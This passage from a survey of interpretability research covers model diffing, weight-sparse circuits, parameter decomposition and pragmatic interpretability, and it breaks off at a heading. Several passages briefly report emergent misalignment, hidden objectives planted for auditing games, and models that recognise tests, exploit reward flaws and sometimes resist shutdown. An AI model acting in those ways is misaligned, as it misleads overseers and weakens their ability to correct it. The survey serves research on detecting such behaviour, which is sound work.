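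Later studies support the central finding. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open-weight models. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) locates the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares their effects with those of random directions. If this is right, fine-tuning mainly strengthens something the model already had.

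### Readable traces of narrow training

Most researchers test diffing methods on models deliberately fine-tuned to have some odd property. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such models are suspiciously easy to interpret. They studied 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad instructions for baking cakes, from synthetic documents. The others gave harmful advice, played a word-guessing game or had acquired a preference for cats through training on number sequences.

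The researchers compared activations before and after fine-tuning, averaging the difference at each of the first five token positions over 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They translated each average into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token. Depending on the kind of model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. They also used the averages as steering vectors. When they steered a model fine-tuned on text about baking cakes and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began a text about a method for baking cakes.

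GPT-5 then acted as an investigator and identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases when given these results and up to five exchanges with the models. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 exchanges. It scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail in 30% of cases with the results and 1% without them.

The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they took the average difference between the two models' activations and replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along that direction with the base model's value. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested, as expected, but improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them.

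Mixing unrelated text into the training data largely removed the traces. Even one unrelated document for every ten cake documents made a clear difference. With equal amounts of each, none of the investigators averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad topic. Some models also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the reduction.

Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no trace of this kind, so the researchers warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for real ones. The warning also applies to other interpretability tools, such as activation oracles, which researchers have tested on models trained to hide a word. A method can do well on such models by finding a topic that is active everywhere, but ordinary post-training may not leave such a topic behind.

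### Steering a base model into reasoning

Venhoff and colleagues asked what models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering had learned that their base models lacked. They tried to rebuild the reasoning model's abilities by adding simple parts to the base model, rather than listing the differences between the two. If the parts recover most of the improvement, they probably capture most of what changed.

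The researchers first sorted the reasoning into types by averaging a reasoning model's activations over each sentence and training a very small SAE, with 5 to 15 latents, on the averages. Each latent stands for a type of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they then trained a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token where the two models' predictions differ.

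The resulting hybrid generates text one token at a time. If both models prefer the same next token, it uses that token. If they disagree, the SAE reads the reasoning model's activation and selects a kind of step, and the base model produces the token while steered with the corresponding vector. A small trained network sets the steering strength. The researchers then calculated how much of the gap in accuracy the hybrid closed:

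$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

The comparison covered nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models had learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model based on its own answers. Four had learned by distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's written reasoning. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training. Three pairs started from the same 32-billion-weight base model, and the table gives their accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems.

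| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% | 22.7% |

Across three sets of maths problems, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports an average of 11% for distilled models, although the twelve results in its table average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation also teaches it new ones.

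The controls suggest that the vectors matter. On two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model.

But small models and easier problems raise the 76% average. On the two harder sets, the 7- and 32-billion-weight hybrids recovered only 49% to 60%. The hybrid also needs the reasoning model at every token to determine whether the two models disagree and what kind of step comes next, so the experiment doesn't show that a base model could reason this well by itself. The result for distillation is weaker still because, as the researchers acknowledge, they may have failed to find good vectors.

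For reinforcement learning on maths, this is still the best evidence that a useful change can be simple, since at most 15 vectors account for much of a large improvement.

### Models with different architectures

New models often have a different architecture from their predecessors, so their activations can't be compared directly. A crosscoder can still compare the models because it learns separate directions for each one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used this method to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model.

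Crosscoders tend to favour shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models reduces the loss more. Even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89, using the simpler ratio. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model and kept those latents from contributing to the other. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version found more of the exclusive concepts but also wrongly labelled more latents as exclusive.

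In the real models, it found a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with these latents changed the models' answers as expected. On the Llama and Qwen pair, the standard crosscoder found only a broader, less exclusive version of the Qwen latent.

A reserved latent has a relative norm of 0 or 1 by construction, so its norm is no longer evidence that the concept is exclusive to one model. The researchers instead trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and checked whether a latent had the same effect after translation. The reserved latents more often failed to transfer, as exclusive latents should. But an earlier paper by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that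 exclusive latents tend to respond to several unrelated things, so many of them may be hard to interpret.

Researchers originally compared a model before and after training because they expected the difference to be smaller than the model. Nothing suggests that this is true of two separately trained models, which may differ in thousands of ways.

### Simple baselines for diffing

As with SAEs, simpler methods have turned out to be competitive. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only the logits. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text, lists the tokens whose logits fine-tuning has raised most at each position, and counts how often each token is listed. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes gives "cake" a slightly higher logit even where the word makes no sense. The count reveals this even though the model would almost never write "cake" in those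 places.

Kocher and colleagues tested the method on models trained with up to two parts of unrelated text for every part of fine-tuning data. At every ratio, it found more relevant tokens than average activation differences did, and a GPT-5 investigator did better with its results than with those differences. On models with implanted biases, a single pass found tokens related to more than a third of the biases. A version that groups tokens by how often they rise together separated cakes from Python comments in a model trained on both. It also produced a group of fragments in capitals, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

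In the earlier comparison, GPT-5 did badly without activation differences, but it could only chat with the models and read their replies. These results show that much of the missing information was in the models' outputs, in the logits of words they were unlikely to choose. However, the method needs the full logits of both models, which commercial providers rarely offer, and in its basic form both models must split text into the same tokens.

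*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE-based diffing with language models that describe behavioural differences. Its improved language model baseline performed about as well as the SAE method and usually found more abstract differences. The baseline may be enough for an auditor who wants to know how an update changed a model's behaviour, but it doesn't help explain what happens inside the model, which is what SAEs and crosscoders were supposed to add.

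### What both models share

Comparing two models can reveal only how they differ. If a base model adds numbers with a bag of heuristics and fine-tuning doesn't change them, the comparison won't show how the model adds. It will also miss a dangerous tendency that comes from pretraining and survives unchanged. Finding no worrying difference between a model and its predecessor is therefore reassuring only if there is good reason to trust the predecessor.

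Even when a method finds a real change, explaining it usually depends on mechanisms the model already had before the additional training. The persona study shows that fine-tuning strengthens a toxic character, but not how GPT-4o represents a character or how that representation leads to advice about robbing a bank. OpenAI's team thought that understanding how the latents interact might require circuit analysis. The hybrid experiment likewise identifies vectors that make a base model check its work, but doesn't explain how the model does this.

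Crosscoders also can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from one that the base model already had but used in different contexts. Minder and colleagues describe this as an open problem. The distinction matters for the assumption behind diffing, because a new mechanism would need its own explanation, whereas an old one may only need an account of when it is now active.

Researchers can cover more of a model's training by comparing it with an earlier version. For example, comparing a chat model with its base model covers all the training after pretraining, and the traces of narrow fine-tuning remained readable in that larger difference. But explaining what pretraining produced would require a comparison with an untrained network, and that difference would include everything the model has learned.

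## Sparser models and decomposed weights as routes to complete circuits

Some researchers still looked for complete circuits but changed what they searched. A team at OpenAI trained new language models with few enough connections for people to follow. Other researchers left existing models unchanged and divided their weights, instead of their activations, into new parts.

### Training with most weights at zero

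In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron can read from and write to every entry of the residual stream. Researchers call such a model dense, and its many connections make superposition easy. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) discouraged superposition by forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero, which left each neuron with too few connections to spread a concept out.

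The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The models started out dense, and the number of nonzero weights usually fell gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end. The researchers also limited the activations, usually allowing a quarter of the values at each location to be nonzero.

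The researchers then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The nodes in these circuits are much smaller than attention heads. Each node is one neuron, one channel (an entry of the vectors that a head computes), or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight connecting two nodes.

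To prune the model, they gave each node $i$ a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays in the circuit and 0 if it doesn't:

$$x_i' = m_i\,x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the pretraining data. Training sets the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node kept. The switches jump from 0 to 1, which leaves no useful gradient, so the researchers used the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

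This ablation is stricter than the one used for the indirect-object circuit, which preserved the grammar of the sentence. Averaging over all pretraining data removes that grammatical information too, so the circuit has to do everything that distinguishes the task from ordinary code.

### The circuit that closes a string

In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron activates at an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

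A later attention head then carries the answer forward. It uses the neuron that detects quotation marks to decide where to attend, and the one that tells them apart to decide what to copy. If $k_j$ and $v_j$ are these two signals at token $j$, and $q$ is the signal from the current token, the head computes

$$\text{output} = \sum_j \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q k_i}}\, v_j$$

In this circuit, $q$ is practically constant. Suppose $q k_j$ is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at 49 other tokens. The opening mark then gets about 98% of the attention, because $e^8$ is about 2,981 and each other token contributes only $e^0 = 1$. The output is close to the opening mark's $v_j$, which is positive if the string needs a double mark and negative if it needs a single one.

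Gao and colleagues also traced how a model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. They found that the unpruned model does fail on long nested lists, as do dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list can cause the opposite error.

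These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the extra "Mary" in the indirect-object study, since few people would think to test a model on list length without knowing that it takes an average. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, spent about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple.

The parts of both circuits are also used in other computations. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string circuit have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and the parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace the bracket circuit without first choosing a task.

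### A fair comparison of circuit sizes

The fairest comparison is between a sparse model and a dense one that predict code equally well. At the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact also sharply reduced performance. The researchers could make the circuits as accurate as they liked by adding edges, so there is still a long tail of edges that contribute to performance.

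In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao writes that his team's new circuits explain behaviours roughly as complex as the one the indirect-object circuit explains, but with about half a dozen channels and neurons, whereas that circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each. He acknowledges that his team built new models to be interpretable, while Wang and colleagues had to explain an existing one.

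The tasks also differ, which is another reason for caution. Closing a string requires the model to remember one of two possibilities, whereas the indirect-object circuit has to work for any pair of names. The task of recalling whether a variable holds a set or a string is a closer match. Its circuit uses two heads in sequence, and Gao and colleagues describe it as only partially interpretable. The comparison therefore shows that training can make circuits much simpler, but not that researchers have become much better at finding them in ordinary models.

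### Doubts about the pruned circuits

Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, they found it much harder to preserve performance when they replaced irrelevant activations with values from other inputs than when they used averages. When they forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values, performance held on some tasks but not others, so activations with the same supposed meaning are not always interchangeable. They also rescaled the final logits after pruning, and say it's unclear whether this is principled.

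In February 2026, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, by a participant in Anthropic's fellows programme, replicated the main results but reported evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computation. Pruning could plausibly cause this mismatch, because it looks for any small set of nodes that can do the task once everything else is frozen, and the intact model may do the task another way.

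In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights without choosing a task. They ablated nonzero MLP weights one at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "the word follows an opening quotation mark".

To test a rule, they ablated the weight, then restored it only where the rule applied and, in a second test, only where it didn't. Suppose ablating the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, that recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.009, that recovers only 10%. A rule had to score at least 75% on the first test and at most 25% on the second. It also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens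 and keep working on new text.

By this standard, 15.0% of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule, as did 9.6% of those from a sparse model trained on simple stories. This compares with 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture as the story model and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the sampled weights that mattered most to the loss had a reliable rule. So sparse training seems to make the weights themselves more meaningful, not just the circuits that pruning selects. But most of the nonzero weights still have no short description, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

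### Bridges to models that already exist

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability, because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and scattered zeros waste most of that capacity. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable.

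They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention layer and every MLP. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions.

If the translation works, a change to one readable node in the sparse model should have a predictable effect in the dense one. The researchers took the channel that distinguishes the two kinds of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

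Both models had only four layers, and the team calls the results preliminary. The experiments show that the bridge carries a usable direction, much like a steering vector, from one model to the other. They leave open whether the dense model computes that direction in the same way as the sparse one.

It might also be possible to find a sparse model inside a dense one. The Transformer Circuits Thread discusses interference weights, which are connections that appear between features only because all features share the same small residual stream. Two features that never interact on real text can still seem strongly connected. If researchers could identify and remove these connections, they might be left with the ones that matter. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) is another attempt to extract circuits from a model's weights.

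### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition keeps the dense model and writes its weights as a sum of components. Adding up any subset of the components still gives a set of weights for the same network, whereas a transcoder can compute its output in ways the original model doesn't.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists the properties researchers want when they split a network's weights into components. The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple. The first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (January 2025), uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, adds up the most important ones, and runs the network again with only those. Training adjusts the components until this second run gives the original output,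 and a penalty keeps each component simple.

Every component in that version is as large as the whole network, which uses too much memory for all but tiny models. The stochastic version, published in June 2025, splits each weight matrix separately into pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent measures how much of the direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ is in its input and writes that amount of $\mathbf{u}_c$ to its output. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, a full-size component has about 2.4 million numbers, while a subcomponent has 3,840. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

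The stochastic version also replaces the gradient estimate with a small network that predicts which subcomponents an input needs. Training then ablates the others by random amounts and penalises any change in the output.

On toy models, where researchers know the right answer in advance, these methods recovered mechanisms in superposition or that don't line up with individual neurons, heads or layers. Researchers also used the approach to find the heads responsible for induction in a toy transformer and applied the stochastic version to one layer of GPT-2 small.

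### Choosing the worst possible ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a complete language model. Their main change was to make the ablations adversarial. Each subcomponent has a predicted importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token, and the test runs the model with altered weights

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

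An unimportant subcomponent, with $g_c = 0$, can have any strength from zero to full. The researchers chose strengths at random and also searched for the combination that changed the model's output most. They trained the decomposition to keep that change small.

The adversarial test catches errors that ordinary ablation misses. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a circuit that omits both would pass a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together. The adversarial test can remove only one, which shifts the logit by 5, so it counts both as important.

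The stricter test also rules out a decomposition that merely memorises the training texts. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for each text that gives the right output for it. Every text would then need just one component, but the components would not explain how the model works. This decomposition fails the stricter test because the components for other texts can stay switched on, and they would spoil the output.

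The model has four layers and 67 million weights, just over half as many as GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token.

With all its subcomponents active, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero predicted importance raised the loss to 2.94, about what the original model achieved 12% of the way through its training. At the same sparsity, the decomposition reproduced the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, but it had been trained to match those predictions, while the transcoders had been trained to match activations. It no longer had a clear advantage when the researchers gave the methods the same objectives.

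The decomposition is also far from passing the adversarial test. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 25 after 160 steps, so supposedly unimportant parts can wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every search, because an adversary can exploit faint noise in parts that the model hardly uses. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

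### Six parts or a hundred and fifty

The researchers built circuits for single prompts in two ways. In the first, they pruned with all the unneeded subcomponents switched off. In the second, they also let an adversary choose those subcomponents' strengths.

| Prompt and next token | Probability in the intact model | Parts with the rest switched off | Parts with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The princess lost", then "her" | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
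| "The prince lost", then "his" | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |
| "< u , v", then ">" | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |

The six parts for "her" form an easily understood circuit. One pathway carries information from "princess" to the next word, and another responds to the verb "lost". With these six alone, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the intact model. But when the adversary controls the other parts, the probability falls below 0.0005, because the six parts can't suppress the pathways that favour other words.

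This is a concrete version of the core and long tail that Google DeepMind's team proposed. It also supports the worry about the pruned sparse circuits, since a small circuit can do a task very well and still be a poor account of how the model does it. The larger circuits aren't complete either. Even with all 160 parts of the circuit for "his", the adversary reduced the probability from 0.512 to 0.383, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain every part.

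The circuit for the closing angle bracket does a job much like closing a string, but it has 158 parts, while OpenAI's string-closing circuit has 12 nodes. The units and models differ, but the result suggests that much of a circuit's apparent simplicity can come from the test researchers apply. Ablating two of the bracket circuit's MLP subcomponents lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046 and shifted the model's predictions towards other closing symbols such as ")". Those two parts seem to determine which kind of bracket to close, while others register that something is open.

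The method also splits attention matrices, so it partly explains why the model attends to the opening bracket. Attribution graphs with frozen attention leave this out. In the third layer, subcomponents that respond to an unclosed bracket direct attention to positions where others mark an opening bracket. Many of these subcomponents extend over several heads, so analyzing one head at a time would have divided them.

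The researchers also changed by hand what one subcomponent writes, so that the model would complete any emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked, but LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with less disruption elsewhere. They had also picked a behaviour with unusually specialised subcomponents.

Even with a perfect decomposition, the graphs would show which subcomponents influence one another, but not what the MLP neurons compute when several subcomponents feed into them at once. Nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph without running the model.

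### Models with fewer than 1,500 weights

Even the smallest of these language models has millions of weights. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of far smaller networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights each, as test cases for understanding a network completely. The largest that ARC's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They failed to reach that level of understanding for one with 432 weights, despite substantial effort.

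That network reads ten numbers in turn and has to say which position held the second-largest. It has 16 neurons, and it updates their activations $\mathbf{h}$ after each number $x_t$:

$$\mathbf{h}_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hh}\,\mathbf{h}_t + W_{hi}\,x_t)$$

A third matrix turns the final activations into a score for each position. The network is right 95.3% of the time.

ARC asks for more than a description of the algorithm. An explanation has to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. The estimate should be at least as good as one from random testing with the same amount of computation. This is a demanding baseline. With 10,000 random sequences, the typical error for the 432-weight network would be

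$$\sqrt{\frac{0.953 \times 0.047}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.002$$

or about 0.2 percentage points.

To judge whether a network is fully understood, ARC also counts how many surprising facts the explanation relies on. A yes-or-no fact that could equally have gone either way counts as one bit. ARC's researchers applied this to a network with ten weights that compares two numbers. They checked all six regions in which its output is a simple linear function. They counted 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for which of two coefficients was larger in four regions, and about 22 for two pairs of coefficients being almost exactly equal. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much information as training had to put in, which would leave nothing to explain. The analysis also predicts the network's error rate of about 1 in 13,000.

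The 432-weight network has too many regions to check them all, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers looked for features instead. One neuron holds roughly the largest number up to the previous step, and another holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. Others track the largest number with one recent number left out, which helps find the second-largest number. For 3, 9 and 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 9, 7 and 9, and the smallest of these, 7, is the second-largest number. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

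The researchers' explanation covers five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have dense connections. The researchers could not match most of the network's neurons to those in their own version or account for the approximation errors. So they had a plausible algorithm, but could not use it to calculate why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 90% or 99%.

AlgZoo shows how far the field is from complete understanding, if that includes explaining a model's mistakes. It doesn't show that small networks can't be explained at all. ARC's partial account would compare well with many published circuits, none of which comes with an estimate of the model's accuracy derived from its weights. The five neurons that ARC explained were the ones with few strong connections, which fits OpenAI's view that dense connections are a large part of the problem.

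### Whether small models can teach enough about large ones

The obvious objection to all this work is that it may never work on the models people want to understand. In a comment on leogao's announcement of the sparse-model paper (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits. He suggested that the goals and principles behind an important decision presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels.

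Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in capable models, even under optimistic assumptions. They hope automated tools could help people understand these circuits. They also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case reducing the compute needed for sparse training wouldn't help.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that full understanding is possible, because models absorb more detail from the world than any person can hold. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The adversarial test illustrates this difficulty, since parts of the model that seemed irrelevant to predicting "her" could overturn the prediction.

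Gao replies that a method doesn't have to work on the largest models to be useful. Researchers who fully understood a model like GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, might find patterns that recur in other models and use them to build better tools for GPT-2. His team proposes a series of interpretable models, with the most capable matching GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. For larger models, the team suggests using bridges to study only a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal.

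This reply holds only if large dense models use the same mechanisms as small sparse ones, and there is little evidence that they do. The failure on long lists carried over to dense models, but only to ones of similar ability. Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts, but they can do so while computing their predictions differently. The evidence would be stronger if researchers used a mechanism they first understood in a small sparse model to find something unexpected in a large dense one.

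## Do the new agendas abandon mechanistic ambition?

Researchers have used "understanding a model" to mean at least three goals, and a group can drop one while pursuing another. The first is to account for everything a network computes. Apart from a few projects on small models, most of the work described so far has stopped trying to do this. Much of it still pursues the second goal, which is to find the causes of particular behaviours. The third is to rule out failures that have not yet appeared, which nobody could do before the agendas changed and nobody can do now.

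### Three goals behind one word

The most ambitious goal is full reverse-engineering, or describing everything a network computes, including its many minor heuristics and the reasons for its mistakes. ARC's researchers could not fully reverse-engineer a network of 432 weights in this sense.

A causal explanation is narrower. It covers a chosen behaviour on a stated range of inputs, identifies what produces it, and predicts to a stated accuracy what will happen when someone intervenes. For example, the indirect-object circuit reaches 87% of GPT-2 small's score on sentences from 15 templates, leaving a measured gap of 13%.

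The third goal is assurance, which means knowing a model well enough to rule out hidden failures, such as good behaviour that stops when a particular trigger appears. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recalls the hope that researchers would fully reverse-engineer a model and then be certain it contained no deception. He thinks the field became too attached to that idea.

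A good causal explanation provides little assurance. The podcast host Rob Wiblin pointed out in a July 2025 interview with Nanda that even if researchers understood 90% of what happens in a model, deception could be in the other 10%.

Assurance might not require full reverse-engineering, though. Suppose the parts of a model that researchers can explain favour refusing a dangerous request by a margin of $m$ logits, and the unexplained parts can shift that margin by at most $b$. If

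$$b < m$$

for every dangerous request, refusing always remains the more likely response, and nobody needs to know what the unexplained parts compute. The difficulty is finding a value of $b$ that anyone can trust. The adversarial ablations of Bushnaq and colleagues look for the worst case one prediction at a time, and so far they show that supposedly unimportant parts can overturn the answer.

The table judges each change of agenda against the three goals.

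| Change of agenda | Full reverse-engineering | Causal explanation | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs with error nodes | Postponed, with the gaps marked | Kept, one prompt at a time | Little, since a pathway can run through an error node |
| SAEs as a tool for discovery | Dropped | Only together with interventions | Can reveal an unexpected problem but not show that there is none |
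| Probes and steering vectors | Never attempted | Coarse, since steering shows an effect but not how it arises | Limited to concepts chosen in advance |
| Text descriptions of activations | Never attempted | Suggest hypotheses for other methods to test | Little, since descriptions omit things and invent others |
| Model diffing | Replaced by explaining a change | Sometimes, when steering confirms the difference | Only as good as the trust in the earlier model |
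| Weight-sparse models | Kept, for small models | Kept, though pruned circuits may be unfaithful | None yet for models in use |
| Parameter decomposition | Kept, for small models | Kept, with the strictest tests | Tests for it directly and so far fails |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | Never attempted | Possible, by changing the prompt and watching the behaviour | Depends on the model having to write its reasoning down |

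A group that moves from circuits to probes has therefore given up full reverse-engineering, but it may not have given up causal explanation. The Sonnet 4.5 study presented evidence that recognising a test had improved a commercial model's behaviour, and it did so without finding a circuit. This causal claim is coarse, but no complete circuit has ever supported a similar claim about a model that large.

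Many causal explanations may also never add up to a full one. In the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a mathematician asked whether researchers might explain a model on each small region of its inputs and still have no explanation that holds for all of them. The arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B come close to this, because each rule covers a range of sums and no single procedure covers them all. If most behaviours are like that, researchers could keep explaining regions without getting closer to finishing, and the model could still fail in a region they had not examined.

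### Google DeepMind's premises

Google DeepMind's researchers say their main priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to go well for humanity, but that they would take roughly the same approach if they had other goals. Someone who only wants to know how networks work can ignore much of their advice on choosing problems, though they think even that person should check insights against objective tasks.

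They also want their work to pay off within about ten years, partly because they give substantial probability to AGI arriving in two to five years and think those cases are the most important to influence. They would want this even if AGI were 20 years away, because they believe long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and that research with frequent feedback moves faster.

The models have also changed, so researchers can now experiment on problems they could once only reason about. Before 2025, they had theorised about models that behave differently under evaluation but had hardly seen any. Now models recognise tests, exploit flaws in their rewards and sometimes resist being shut down. Researchers can also train a model to have a particular hidden goal, then check their methods against that known answer.

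Finally, the team was disappointed with what ambitious work had achieved, including its own. Most existing techniques work poorly on large models that reason at length and act through software tools, which are the models that matter most for safety.

The researchers say in a footnote that their picture of a legible core surrounded by messy heuristics was "not a crux", meaning that their decision to change course did not depend on it. If the long tail of heuristics proved tidier than it looks, that would not by itself show that they were wrong to change course. They now regard the new approach's apparent usefulness as the strongest argument for it, and later work can confirm or refute that usefulness.

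Their most contestable proposal is to judge the old approach, ambitious reverse-engineering, by how much it helps with tasks rather than by how small its approximation error is. Someone who values understanding for its own sake, or who expects it to be useful only when it is nearly complete, has no reason to accept that test.

### Proxy tasks

A proxy task is supposed to prevent researchers from fooling themselves. They first choose a goal that would help with AGI safety but that they can't test yet, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested. Google DeepMind calls this the North Star. They then choose something measurable in today's models that tracks it, such as suppressing one model's recognition of tests. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the larger goal.

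The main argument for working this way is the team's own experience with SAEs. In the first half of 2024, the team improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but it could not say what anyone could do with an error that was lower but still above zero. Nanda doubts he learned much in those months. The team learned far more once it began asking whether SAEs helped with particular tasks.

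A proxy task can also test understanding. In the auditing game, the task was to find a model's hidden objective. A researcher who claims that a single direction controls refusal can predict that removing that direction will make the model comply with harmful requests, and then check. The team asks only that the prediction be about behaviour. It considers "steering with this vector increases blackmail" better evidence than the claim that a latent has a causal effect and a plausible label, because the second claim uses interpretability's own concepts to validate interpretability.

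This is close to what the second goal requires, and many of the causal tests in earlier sections would qualify. The difference is that a researcher with a proxy task can stop when the prediction succeeds, even if most of the mechanism is still unexplained.

### Starting with the simplest method

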